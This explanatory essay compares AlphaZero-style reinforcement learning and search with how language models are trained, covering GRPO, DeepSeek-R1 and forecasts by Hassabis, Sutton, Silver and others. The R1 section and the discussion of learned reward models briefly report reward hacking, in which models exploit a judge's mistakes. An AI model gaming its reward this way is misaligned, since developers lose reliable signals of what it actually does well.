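# Will reinforcement learning and search drive the next major advances in frontier AI models?

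## How game-playing programs and language models learn

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a reward for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned the reward. Search is computation that a program does before making a choice. The program generates several candidate moves, answers or pieces of code, compares them, and extends the better ones. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, combined RL and search in AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and in its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero.

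Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn differently. They start by predicting text, most of it written by people. Since 2024 their developers have added RL on a growing scale. Some of the best-known researchers in the field expect RL and search to shape the next generations of general-purpose models. Others expect the next large gains to come from more training on text, models that keep learning on the job, new architectures, or AI systems that do AI research. This disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the Go programs did and which of their methods language models now use.

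A few terms serve for both kinds of system. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible next action. Here the rule is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers (its weights) change a little at each step of training. In Go an action is a move. For a language model it is the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. A value estimate is a forecast of the final result from the present situation. The reward is the score that actually arrives, and in Go it arrives only when the game is over, so nothing in the rules marks a move in the middle as good or bad. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. (Go programmers also use that word for quick games that a program plays out to judge a position; "playout" will do for those.)

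### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero has the simplest design of the three programs. Silver, Hubert and colleagues built it around a single network (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). The network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move, *p*, and a value estimate, *v*, between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win. Its weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

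Before each move, the program runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) rather than playing directly from *p*. MCTS grows a tree of possible continuations and visits promising branches more often. A complete tree would be too large to build, since a Go board offers 361 opening moves and a game can last 300 moves. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, explained the steps in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*. In each simulation, the program starts at the current position and picks moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. It adds that position to the tree, and the network evaluates it. The program then carries the value back up the path and updates the average for each move.

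The choice of move on the way down follows a formula. The program takes the move with the highest sum *Q* + *U*, where *Q* is the average value found behind that move so far and *U* is a bonus for moves that it has neglected:

U = c · P · √N / (1 + n)

*P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of visits to the present position, *n* is the number of visits to the move itself, and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* = 1 and the position has 100 visits. Move A, with an average value of 0.10, a probability of 0.6 and 80 visits, scores 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.17. Move B, with an average value of 0.05, a probability of 0.2 and 9 visits, scores 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, so the next simulation goes to B. If later simulations of B give low values, its average falls and its bonus shrinks, and the search returns to A.

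When the simulations are done, the visit counts become a new set of move probabilities, *π*. A move with 600 of the 800 visits gets a probability of 75%. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues), which introduced AlphaGo Zero, calls the search a "policy improvement operator" because moves chosen using *π* are usually much stronger than those chosen by the raw network.

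The program plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules give the result *z*: +1, 0 or −1. Then training adjusts the weights to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the value estimate approaches the true result, and the second shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search. The third penalizes large weights *θ* (its *c* is a different constant from the one above). The updated network guides the search in the next games, and its better estimates lead the search to better moves. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess and 21 million games of Go during training.

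The search supplies a target for every move, even in a lost game, so the program doesn't have to work out from the final score alone which of 200 moves was the mistake. This matters a good deal for the comparison with language models. Jang warned that the search is not guaranteed to improve on the raw network, because errors in the value estimates at the tips of the tree travel up and can lead it to recommend worse moves. The program corrects these estimates against the results of finished games, which are scored by the rules.

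Search also improves play after training. The fully trained AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. Its raw network, playing its most probable move without looking ahead, was rated 3,055. That is a gap of 2,130 points, on a scale where a gap of only 200 corresponds to a 75% chance of winning for the stronger player.

### From human games to rules alone

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the original AlphaGo, which used a policy network to select moves and a value network to evaluate positions. The policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts and was then refined with RL. The value network learned to predict who would win when the policy network played itself. During a match, MCTS used both networks and fast playouts to the end of the game.

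AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned without human games, starting from random moves and knowing only the rules. It also merged the two networks into one and used no playouts. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

Most of the improvement between the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol and AlphaGo Zero came while the program still used human data. The Lee Sedol version rated 3,739 Elo and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. An intermediate program, AlphaGo Master, rated 4,858 using the new algorithm and architecture together with human data and hand-made features. Changes to the network also made a large difference. A more modern architecture added over 600 Elo points by itself, and merging the separate policy and value networks added around 600 more. Other results suggest that human data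 may have been holding the program back. AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves, and although it predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, the self-taught player was beating it within the first day of training.

AlphaZero dropped the remaining Go-specific features, such as the use of the board's symmetries, and ran one algorithm with nearly the same settings on Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so no single network played all three. AlphaZero lost none of 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, though it examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

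The rules of a game give this method a great deal to work with. The program can use them to determine exactly what position follows from any move, so its search can look ahead without error, and to score every finished game exactly. Few tasks outside games and formal mathematics allow both.

### How developers train a language model

Language models start from far more human data than AlphaGo used. One of the best-documented recent examples is K2-Horizon, a family of six open models from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The paper *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the whole training process.

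The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, much of it synthetic (generated by other models). This stage took most of the computation and gave the model most of its knowledge. The result is a base model, which can continue any text plausibly but has had little training to make it useful.

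Many developers now insert a further stage, called "midtraining". *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip maker NVIDIA, reported that frontier models generally have this stage and that little has been published about how developers build it. The K2 Team's version used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, including very long documents and records of AI agents using tools.

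Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to predict the next token, but on requests paired with good responses, which the model learns to imitate. In RL, the model produces its own responses, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), a second model trained on people's preferences rates each response. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result. Nathan Lambert gave two simple examples of this in *Lecture 5* of his course on the subject. A model asked for the sum of all primes below 20 earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77. A model asked to write a function for the Fibonacci numbers earns the reward if the function returns 55 for the tenth. RLHF and RLVR use the same underlying algorithms, but the source of the score makes a large practical difference.

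For longer tasks, developers package a task with its tools and automatic check into an RL environment, where a model can attempt it many times. The K2 Team used such environments to train five specialist copies of its largest model, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (which included declining to answer when unsure). It then merged their weights into one model and finished with a round of SFT to improve what the merged model still did badly. SFT usually comes before RL, but this example shows that it can also come after. Singhal and colleagues cautioned that a very long SFT stage can make a model harder to improve by RL afterwards.

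After a model is released, its weights normally stay fixed until the developer trains a new version. Continual learning means updating the weights using data the model processes while in use.

### The group-relative advantage

RL on a language model needs a way to judge whether an answer was better or worse than expected. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate value. This network is usually about as large as the model itself, so it adds substantially to the memory and compute required. It is also hard to train well, because it has to make sensible forecasts at every token, while the reward normally arrives only after the last one.

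Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek proposed a cheaper method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which they named group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and the average reward of the group takes the place of the value estimate. The advantage of answer *i*, meaning how much better it did than its group, is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

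If a model gives four answers to one question and only the first is correct, the rewards might be 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean reward is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean average 0.1875, and the square root of that, 0.433, is the standard deviation. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct answer and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones. GRPO limits how far a single update can move the model, and its original form also penalizes drift from a reference copy.

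GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, whereas AlphaZero has a separate target for each move. GRPO therefore reinforces a lucky guess in a correct solution as much as the step that solved the problem, and discourages a sound step in a failed solution as much as the mistake that ruined it. It depends on these errors averaging out over many attempts.

With right-or-wrong rewards the sizes depend only on how many answers in the group succeed. For a correct answer the advantage is the square root of the number wrong divided by the number right, as *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) sets out, so rare successes weigh most:

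| Correct answers out of 4 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none to penalize |

The most important case is the top row, where all four answers fail. Every reward then equals the mean, so every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, however close one of the attempts came. (The standard deviation is also zero, and training code treats the result as an advantage of zero.) The same happens when all four answers succeed, though the model then has less left to learn.

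All-wrong groups are common. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports that they made up 36% of the groups in a run with one small model and 25% with a somewhat larger one. Developers try to reduce them by choosing questions of medium difficulty. Lambert listed several projects that kept only questions the model already solved roughly 20% to 80% of the time, and some also discard groups with a uniform result and draw new ones. Such filtering does not reliably help. In the same two runs, a filter cut the all-wrong share to 15% and 10%, but only the smaller model improved as a result.

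Larger groups of attempts extend this limit but don't remove it. If a model solves a problem once in ten tries, a group of 16 attempts will contain at least one success about 81% of the time. If it solves the problem once in a hundred tries, that falls to 15%. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. This kind of RL can only strengthen what appears in the samples, so it needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes. Lambert gave the weakness of base models before about 2024 as one reason the method didn't work earlier. AlphaZero could start from random play because a beginner playing an equally weak beginner still wins about half the time, whereas a model attempting a hard mathematics problem has no such opponent and may fail every time.

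### DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI showed with o1 in 2024 that RL could produce a model that reasons at length before it answers, but it did not publish the method. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model of comparable strength and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO directly to its existing base model, without supervised fine-tuning. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. The reward gave equal weight to correctness and format. A program judged correctness by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running code against tests. The format reward was mainly for putting the reasoning between a pair of markers before the answer. DeepSeek avoided neural networks as judges in this run because, at large scale, models learn to exploit a judge's mistakes, which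 researchers call reward hacking.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and abandoned failing approaches to try others. This training run included no examples of that behavior. The comparison with AlphaGo Zero that the name suggests is only partly accurate, because AlphaGo Zero began with random weights, while R1-Zero began with a model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including mathematics, that could solve about one AIME problem in six.

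R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model did poorly at writing and general questions. For R1, DeepSeek therefore alternated imitation and RL. It collected a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and fine-tuned the base model on them. It then ran RL on reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced accuracy. Next it had the resulting model generate many answers, kept the best, mixed them with other material and fine-tuned again. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, gives the total for this step as around 800,000 samples. A last round of RL added learned reward models that scored helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used them only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that using them for longer led to reward hacking.

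No part of R1 was wholly new. It was influential because it worked, its recipe was simple, and anyone could download the weights. Lambert called R1 "the catalyst". By February 2025 an open project had reproduced the R1-Zero approach with public code and data, and in April Alibaba's Qwen 3 followed R1's staged recipe. By December DeepSeek had applied the method to models that use tools while they reason.

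### Where reinforcement learning and search can enter

R1 doesn't use tree search, which DeepSeek tried and abandoned, but its reasoning looks much like searching. People who say that "RL and search" will drive progress can therefore mean different things, depending on which part of the system they have in mind.

RL and search can be used during training, which stores their contribution in the weights. GRPO is used this way, as is the part of AlphaZero that trains the network to predict the outcome of its own search, so that a single evaluation of the board can stand in for hundreds of simulations.

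Search can also take place in the model's written reasoning. Within one response, R1-Zero tries a method, finds an error, and goes back to try a different approach, without another program directing it. It learned to do this through RL, but the search itself uses inference compute, the computation a trained model uses when it answers.

Finally, the search can be explicit, run by a separate program around the model. The simplest such program collects many answers from the model and picks one. When DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers from R1-Zero, accuracy on the AIME rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. More elaborate programs build on partial results. In the retrospective *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), named AlphaEvolve, which explores variations of computer code to find better algorithms, and AlphaProof, which combined a language model with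 AlphaZero's learning and search to prove mathematical statements. He also credited the gold-medal result of Gemini's Deep Think mode at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to "an approach inspired by AlphaGo", but did not specify whether the resemblance lay in the training, the written reasoning or a program around the model.

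## The forecast that language models will be joined with reinforcement learning and search

In his retrospective of March 10, 2026, ten years after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Hassabis forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would depend on combining Gemini's world models with AlphaGo's search and planning methods and with specialized tools. A world model predicts how a situation will develop, and DeepMind trains Gemini on video, images and sound as well as text partly so that it will learn one. By tools, Hassabis meant specialist programs that a general model should use for some questions. For example, it can run DeepMind's AlphaFold to predict a protein's structure.

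In January 2026 Hassabis told Alex Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that an AGI must have every cognitive ability people have, including the ability to come up with something like general relativity, and that AGI was five to ten years away. His March forecast is therefore about a distant goal and has little bearing on the next Gemini. In it he also wrote that the latest Gemini models already used some AlphaGo and AlphaZero techniques, but he didn't say which.

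### Hassabis's forecasts since 2023

Hassabis made a version of this forecast in June 2023, while Google was still training Gemini. He told Wired that the model would combine "some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems" with the language abilities of large models. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder shares details on Gemini, Google's next-gen response to GPT-4* presented this as a plan to combine AlphaGo's capabilities with a large language model, and listed tree search among the techniques. But in the words it quoted, Hassabis spoke only of some strengths and named no technique.

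Hassabis explained his reasons to Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Demis Hassabis* on February 28, 2024. He thought large models were necessary for AGI but probably not sufficient, and said DeepMind was working on "AlphaZero-like planning mechanisms" to add to them. These might chain lines of reasoning and search very large spaces of possibilities, which he thought the models of the time could not do. He also expected search to take less computation as models improved. A human grandmaster considers only a few hundred positions before a move, far fewer than even AlphaZero, which suggested to him that the grandmaster has a more accurate model of the game. Patel asked whether RL alone could produce AGI from scratch, the way AlphaZero learned. Hassabis saw no theoretical obstacle, but thought it made no sense to ignore the knowledge already on the web.

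Part of this forecast came true within the year, when OpenAI released o1. That model chains lines of reasoning together within its own written response, whereas Hassabis had described a mechanism on top of the model.

By 2026 he was more specific about the methods but unsure whether they would be enough. In the January interview with Kantrowitz, he leaned toward thinking that AGI needs one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. AlphaZero's methods had achieved some of this in games, but he called games "a lot easier than the messy real world" and said it was not yet clear whether the methods would carry over. In Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, released on April 29, he put the chance that one or two big ideas were still missing at about 50-50. He also said he expected ideas from AlphaGo and AlphaZero to account for many of the advances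 of the next few years, and that DeepMind was revisiting some of them, including MCTS, on a larger scale.

Hassabis's April statement is the most relevant to the next generations of models because it specifies a method and a timeframe of a few years. But he also counted the "thinking" modes of today's models as a return of AlphaGo's ideas, and by that standard the forecast had largely come true before he made it. It could still turn out wrong if it requires a tree search built around a general-purpose model.

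Hassabis made all these statements while he led the laboratory that would carry out the plan. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* that in August 2026 Google moved its AI leadership from London to California under Koray Kavukcuoglu, and that Hassabis stepped back, so his forecasts are now a weaker guide to what Google will fund.

### Legg, Antonoglou and Brown

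Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, argued that originality requires search. He made the argument to Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* on October 26, 2023, a year before reasoning models appeared. He thought the language models of the time mostly blended what people had already written. He contrasted this with Move 37, AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had rated the move as unlikely but plausible, then found by searching that it was very good. Legg did not expect systems to "truly step beyond their training data" until they had powerful search.

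Legg also had a theoretical reason, based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI combines a perfect predictor of sequences with search and a reward signal. No computer can run it, but it suggests that a very good predictor solves much of the problem of building an intelligent agent, and Legg saw large language models as very good predictors. He claimed that search is necessary for a certain kind of creativity, but didn't say that adding it would be enough for AGI. He also expected models to need a new architecture for remembering particular events.

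Ioannis Antonoglou, a founding engineer at DeepMind who worked on AlphaGo and later co-founded Reflection AI, made several forecasts in Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*. AI agents then scored below 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, and he expected them to reach 50% in one to three years and 90% in three to five. He thought developers had at least a year before they ran out of good text, and that synthetic data would then fill the gap without anyone noticing. He called ChatGPT the "AlphaGo moment" for language models and expected their "AlphaZero moment", when more compute turns directly into more intelligence without human intervention, within five years.

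Noam Brown, one of the OpenAI researchers behind o1, previously worked on poker. In 2015, a program from his group at Carnegie Mellon University lost an 80,000-hand match against four professionals. The group's next program, in 2017, planned during play and won. *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), his slides for a Stanford course, draws a parallel with language models. Their training costs had grown rapidly, while an answer from ChatGPT without reasoning cost less than a cent, so there was a lot of room to spend more on each answer. OpenAI's o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad for hours. Programs built around models now run for days or weeks.

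Brown expects inference compute to grow much further and to make the models much more capable. Longer written reasoning or large teams of agents would fulfil this forecast just as well as a tree search. He does not think that reasoning can replace pretraining. According to the hosts' notes on his interview in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, reasoning models could only have come after GPT-4. When o1 came out, Brown told Sequoia Capital only that the team had been convinced that something in this direction was promising, not that it had been following a plan that went back to AlphaGo.

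All four men worked at laboratories that built game-playing programs before they worked on language models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four people with unrelated backgrounds.

### The improvement loop

Antonoglou gave the clearest account of the reasoning behind these forecasts. It has four steps:

1. A model that learns by imitation needs examples to imitate. A reward can favor an answer that nobody has ever written down.
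2. Search finds better answers than the policy gives on its own.
3. Training on the better answers improves the policy, so that it can produce them with less search.
4. The improved policy makes the next round of search better, and the process repeats.

The argument about imitation is plausible for reasoning in particular. People publish many solutions but seldom write out all the thinking that led to them, which is why Antonoglou expected further gains in reasoning to need RL. But RL needs a model that sometimes succeeds, which is another, practical reason to start from a pretrained one, besides the reason Hassabis gave.

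There is direct evidence that search improves language models' answers. Brown cited Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, whose score on a set of competition problems rose from 33.6% to 50.3% when it generated many solutions and took the most common answer. The improvement levels off before 100 samples. Voting fails when the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the correct one, so further improvement requires a way to recognize good answers. AlphaZero uses its value estimates for this. For language models, Antonoglou suggested using a separate reward model or the model's own feedback.

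A program that identifies a bad answer also needs to be able to find a better one. In the April interview, according to a Korean transcript, *딥마인드 Demis Hassabis가 말하는 Agent, Memory, 과학의 미래*, Hassabis said that when today's models play chess, they sometimes identify a move as a blunder, fail to find an alternative, and play it anyway.

Training on the better answers also works to some extent. For R1, DeepSeek kept the best of the model's answers and fine-tuned on them. The selection is important because models trained on their own unselected output have become worse, as Antonoglou acknowledged. The training signal is much coarser than AlphaZero's, since a single reward may have to cover more than 100,000 tokens, as Patel noted when he introduced Jang's lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

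The last step is that the process can repeat until the model is far better than its human examples. This is an analogy from games. AlphaZero did this over millions of games, and Antonoglou forecast an "AlphaZero moment" when language models would do the same.

Repetition makes accurate checking more important. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 10 are right, 2 are wrong but pass the automatic check, and 88 are wrong and fail. The developer trains the model on the 12 that passed. If the model learns to reproduce that mixture exactly, it will be right 83% of the time, up from 10%. But every answer now passes the check, so another round of training changes nothing, even though one answer in six is still wrong. Real training is messier than this, and can end up favoring the wrong answers if they are easier to produce. AlphaZero avoids this problem because the rules of the game always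 determine who won, even if its value estimates were wrong in the middle of the game.

### What games provide and most work does not

In the same Korean transcript, Hassabis gave his own conditions for repeating the success of AlphaGo and AlphaFold. The problem should have a huge number of possible solutions, a clear objective, and either enough data or a simulator. Much scientific work meets these conditions for using today's methods. Finding a drug, for example, means searching an enormous number of compounds for one that treats a disease without side effects.

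Patel added a condition in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He argued that it isn't enough for a program to be able to check a task. The task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel, from the same starting point, as often as the developer likes. Go and two kinds of work compare as follows:

| | Go | Adding a feature to software | Building a company |
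|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of an action | Follows exactly from the rules | Visible on running the code | Depends on how customers and competitors react |
| Result | An exact score at the end of the game | Tests pass or fail, but may miss faults | Profit or loss, perhaps after years |
| Repeated attempts | Unlimited, from any position | Thousands, each on an identical copy | None under the same conditions |

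Self-play also keeps the games from becoming too easy, because the opponent improves along with the player. For a language model, someone has to keep supplying harder problems or train a model to write them.

Exact rules are the easiest of these features to do without. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that Antonoglou helped to lead, learned for itself to predict how a game would respond to its moves, and used these predictions in its search. It mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games this way, and Google has used it to compress YouTube videos. But it still learned from a numerical score and a very large number of attempts. Antonoglou expected AGI to arrive in digital work well before robotics, because developers control what happens inside a computer.

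Patel illustrated the importance of repeated attempts with models' use of ordinary websites and applications. He found that models had improved at such tasks much more slowly than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether a model has ordered the right item from a shop. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Building replicas of common websites solves this problem but takes a great deal of labor. Patel acknowledged other possible causes, such as a shortage of good visual training data, so the slow progress does not prove his point. He expected progress to speed up once AI could build the replicas itself.

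### The bet on RL environments

RL environments give ordinary work a fixed starting point, an automatic score and unlimited attempts, as in a game. According to Patel, the leading laboratories are betting that training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments will give the models general problem-solving skills, including the ability to make progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. A model with that ability could do work for which no environment exists.

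The obvious objection is that models learn inefficiently. Patel estimated that they are a millionth as data-efficient in training as a person. In his account, optimists reply that a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses, so what matters is how quickly the finished model learns within a single session. That speed has improved with more RL. Optimists make a similar argument about learning on the job. A new employee may take six months to become useful, but if a model could keep six months of work in its context window (the text it can consider at one time), it might not need to update its weights.

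This reply is strong for tasks that developers can easily repeat. It doesn't help directly with an election or a court case, where more compute cannot produce more attempts under the same conditions. For those, the bet depends entirely on whether skills carry over from the environments to other work, which Patel called an open empirical question.

The description of the bet is Patel's, and he didn't attribute it to any particular laboratory. The one laboratory leader he quoted was Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had said that a model trained on short contexts and then used on long ones may perform worse. Patel took this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't fully carry over to long ones, though he added that he might be reading too much into it. Amodei was talking about the length of the text, and he neither stated the bet nor refuted it.

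The evidence of where the money is going is better. Scale AI, which supplies training data to DeepMind, Meta and others, said in February that RL made up more than half of its training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). This is one vendor's estimate of its own business, and it doesn't show how laboratories divide their compute. Scale AI sells RL environments, so it benefits if RL training grows, but Chetan Rane, its head of product for those environments, was cautious about how far the training carries over, saying there was proof of "some amount of generalization" but also "fundamental limitations".

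## The forecast that AI will learn from experience instead of human data

Hassabis, Legg, Antonoglou and Brown would all apply RL and search to a model that has already learned from human text. David Silver and Richard Sutton want human data to play a much smaller part, or none. Silver led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind. Sutton invented many of RL's basic methods and won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) forecast that agents will become superhuman mainly by learning from what happens when they act, and that the amount of this experience will eventually far exceed the human data used in today's systems.

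"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives two reasons for the forecast. In mathematics, coding and science, developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data that could improve a strong model, and that data doesn't contain new theorems or inventions. Synthetic data from a fixed procedure helps only until the model becomes too capable to learn from it, whereas an agent that acts in the world keeps meeting new situations as it improves.

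### Streams, actions, rewards and plans

One of Silver and Sutton's examples, a health assistant, illustrates the four changes they expect. The assistant would have a single stream of experience, following a user's sleep and exercise for months and adjusting its advice, while a chatbot typically carries little from one conversation to the next. It would observe and act through more than text, for instance by reading data from a wearable device. Its reward would come from results such as the user's resting heart rate. It would plan with a world model that predicts how the user's body will respond to its advice. It would not have to reason in a human language, since they think a self-learning system could discover more efficient ways to compute.

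The claim about superhuman ability depends most on the change in rewards. In RLHF, a person may judge a cake recipe without anyone baking it, so the model cannot discover a better recipe that the judge underrates. Silver and Sutton would reward the agent when someone eats the cake and enjoys it. They call such a reward "grounded". A person can still provide a grounded reward by reporting the result of the agent's action.

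Users would also need a way to choose what the agent pursues. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that picks and weighs the relevant signals for each user's goal and learns from the user's satisfaction. This network would again be a learned reward model, and DeepSeek's experience with R1 suggests that an agent trained against one for long will exploit its mistakes. Silver and Sutton think feedback could often correct a bad reward over time, but acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed.

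Grounded rewards can also be slow to arrive. If a fitness program takes six months to show results, each user provides two results a year. Many users can provide results in parallel, but an agent that needs ten successive rounds of trial and improvement still needs five years. Silver and Sutton make a similar point about drug trials, and think the delay could slow AI that improves itself.

The essay leaves room for pretrained models. It says that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation, and that a language model could choose the actions an agent considers while planning. On this reading, the forecast is close to Hassabis's. Both authors have since separately taken more radical positions.

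### Sutton's case against language models

In a September 2025 interview, Patel asked Richard Sutton why a language model couldn't be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton answered that such a model learns what a person would say in a situation, not what will happen. He also argued that it has no goal, because predicting the next token correctly changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, in his view, there is no right or wrong thing to say, so the model has no way to check and correct what it knows.

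Patel replied that RL does give models a goal, such as solving a mathematics problem, and that models had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he considered mathematics a special case because the consequences of a mathematical step can be computed, while those of an action in the physical world have to be learned. His criticism is therefore strong against a base model but weaker against one trained with RL. An agent that runs code and reads the error message is observing a consequence, even if its weights stay fixed afterwards.

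Sutton's other argument comes from his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He observed that over 70 years of AI research, building in human knowledge helped at first, but general methods that improve with more computation, chiefly search and learning, eventually did better. Many people cite the essay in support of ever-larger language models. Sutton told Patel that these models fit its argument only partly, because they use enormous computation but also depend on enormous amounts of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

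### Oak Lab

Sutton has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. They explained its plan in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). The plan rests on what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. They argue that this must be true because the world contains other agents just as complex. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. No amount of training beforehand could cover a particular customer's habits or the wear in a particular robot's motors.

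Sutton called synthetic data "a big mistake" for the same reason, since a program that generates it describes a far smaller world than the real one. Javed added that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. For example, a developer training a drone to navigate by echolocation, like a bat, would first need experts who knew what the data should look like. The interviewers objected that newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to build those simulators and keep fixing them after tests on real roads. He also wants agents to learn in simulators, but in ones that the agents build from their own experience and can correct on their own. The objection still has some force, because training in a simulator that needs constant repair can produce a car that drives usefully.

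Continual learning is hard because neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they train on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sutton said it was "totally curable", with two changes to the usual algorithm. Ordinary training changes each weight *w* by

Δwᵢ = −α · gᵢ

where *gᵢ* measures how the error responds to that weight and the step size *α* is typically set for the whole network. Sutton would give every weight its own step size, *αᵢ*, and have the network learn these as well. If a new example gives two weights the same *g*, but one has a step size of 0.0001 and the other 0.01, the first moves a hundredth as far. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, which protects what they store.

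The other change is continual backprop, an algorithm that Sutton's group published in *Nature*. A network starts with varied random weights for training to select from, but that variety runs out as training goes on. Continual backprop keeps adding a few units with new random weights, and ordinary training then strengthens the useful ones. The proposed solution needs both changes because continual backprop mainly preserves the ability to learn new things, while the separate step sizes protect what the network has already learned.

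Besides these changes to how a network learns, the plan covers what it learns. *The Oak Architecture*, the NeurIPS abstract of a talk by Sutton, lists five steps. The agent constructs a feature of its experience, sets itself a subtask based on that feature, learns how to accomplish the subtask, learns a model of what that behavior leads to, and plans with the model. An agent could then plan in large steps, such as flying to another city, without working out every movement.

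MuZero is a counterexample to Sutton's claim, made to Sequoia Capital, that no system in the field learns a model and then plans with it. Sutton expected someone to find one. Javed's narrower claim is easier to defend. He said no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself.

Javed accepts pretraining but objects to freezing the weights afterwards. He thinks these algorithms would require training a new foundation model from scratch, because the network has to learn its step sizes while it learns everything else. He also expects results to get worse before they improve, and thinks that large laboratories with products to sell cannot accept such a decline. Sutton hopes to have much better continual learning within a couple of years. For now, the claim that forgetting is curable remains untested at the size of a leading language model.

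### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has gone further with his London company, Ineffable Intelligence, which plans to build a "superlearner" that discovers everything from its own experience, starting with basic motor skills. Its investors Huang and Lin summarized the method in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." Silver told NVIDIA that researchers have largely solved the easier problem of building systems that know what humans know, and that the harder problem is building systems that discover new knowledge.

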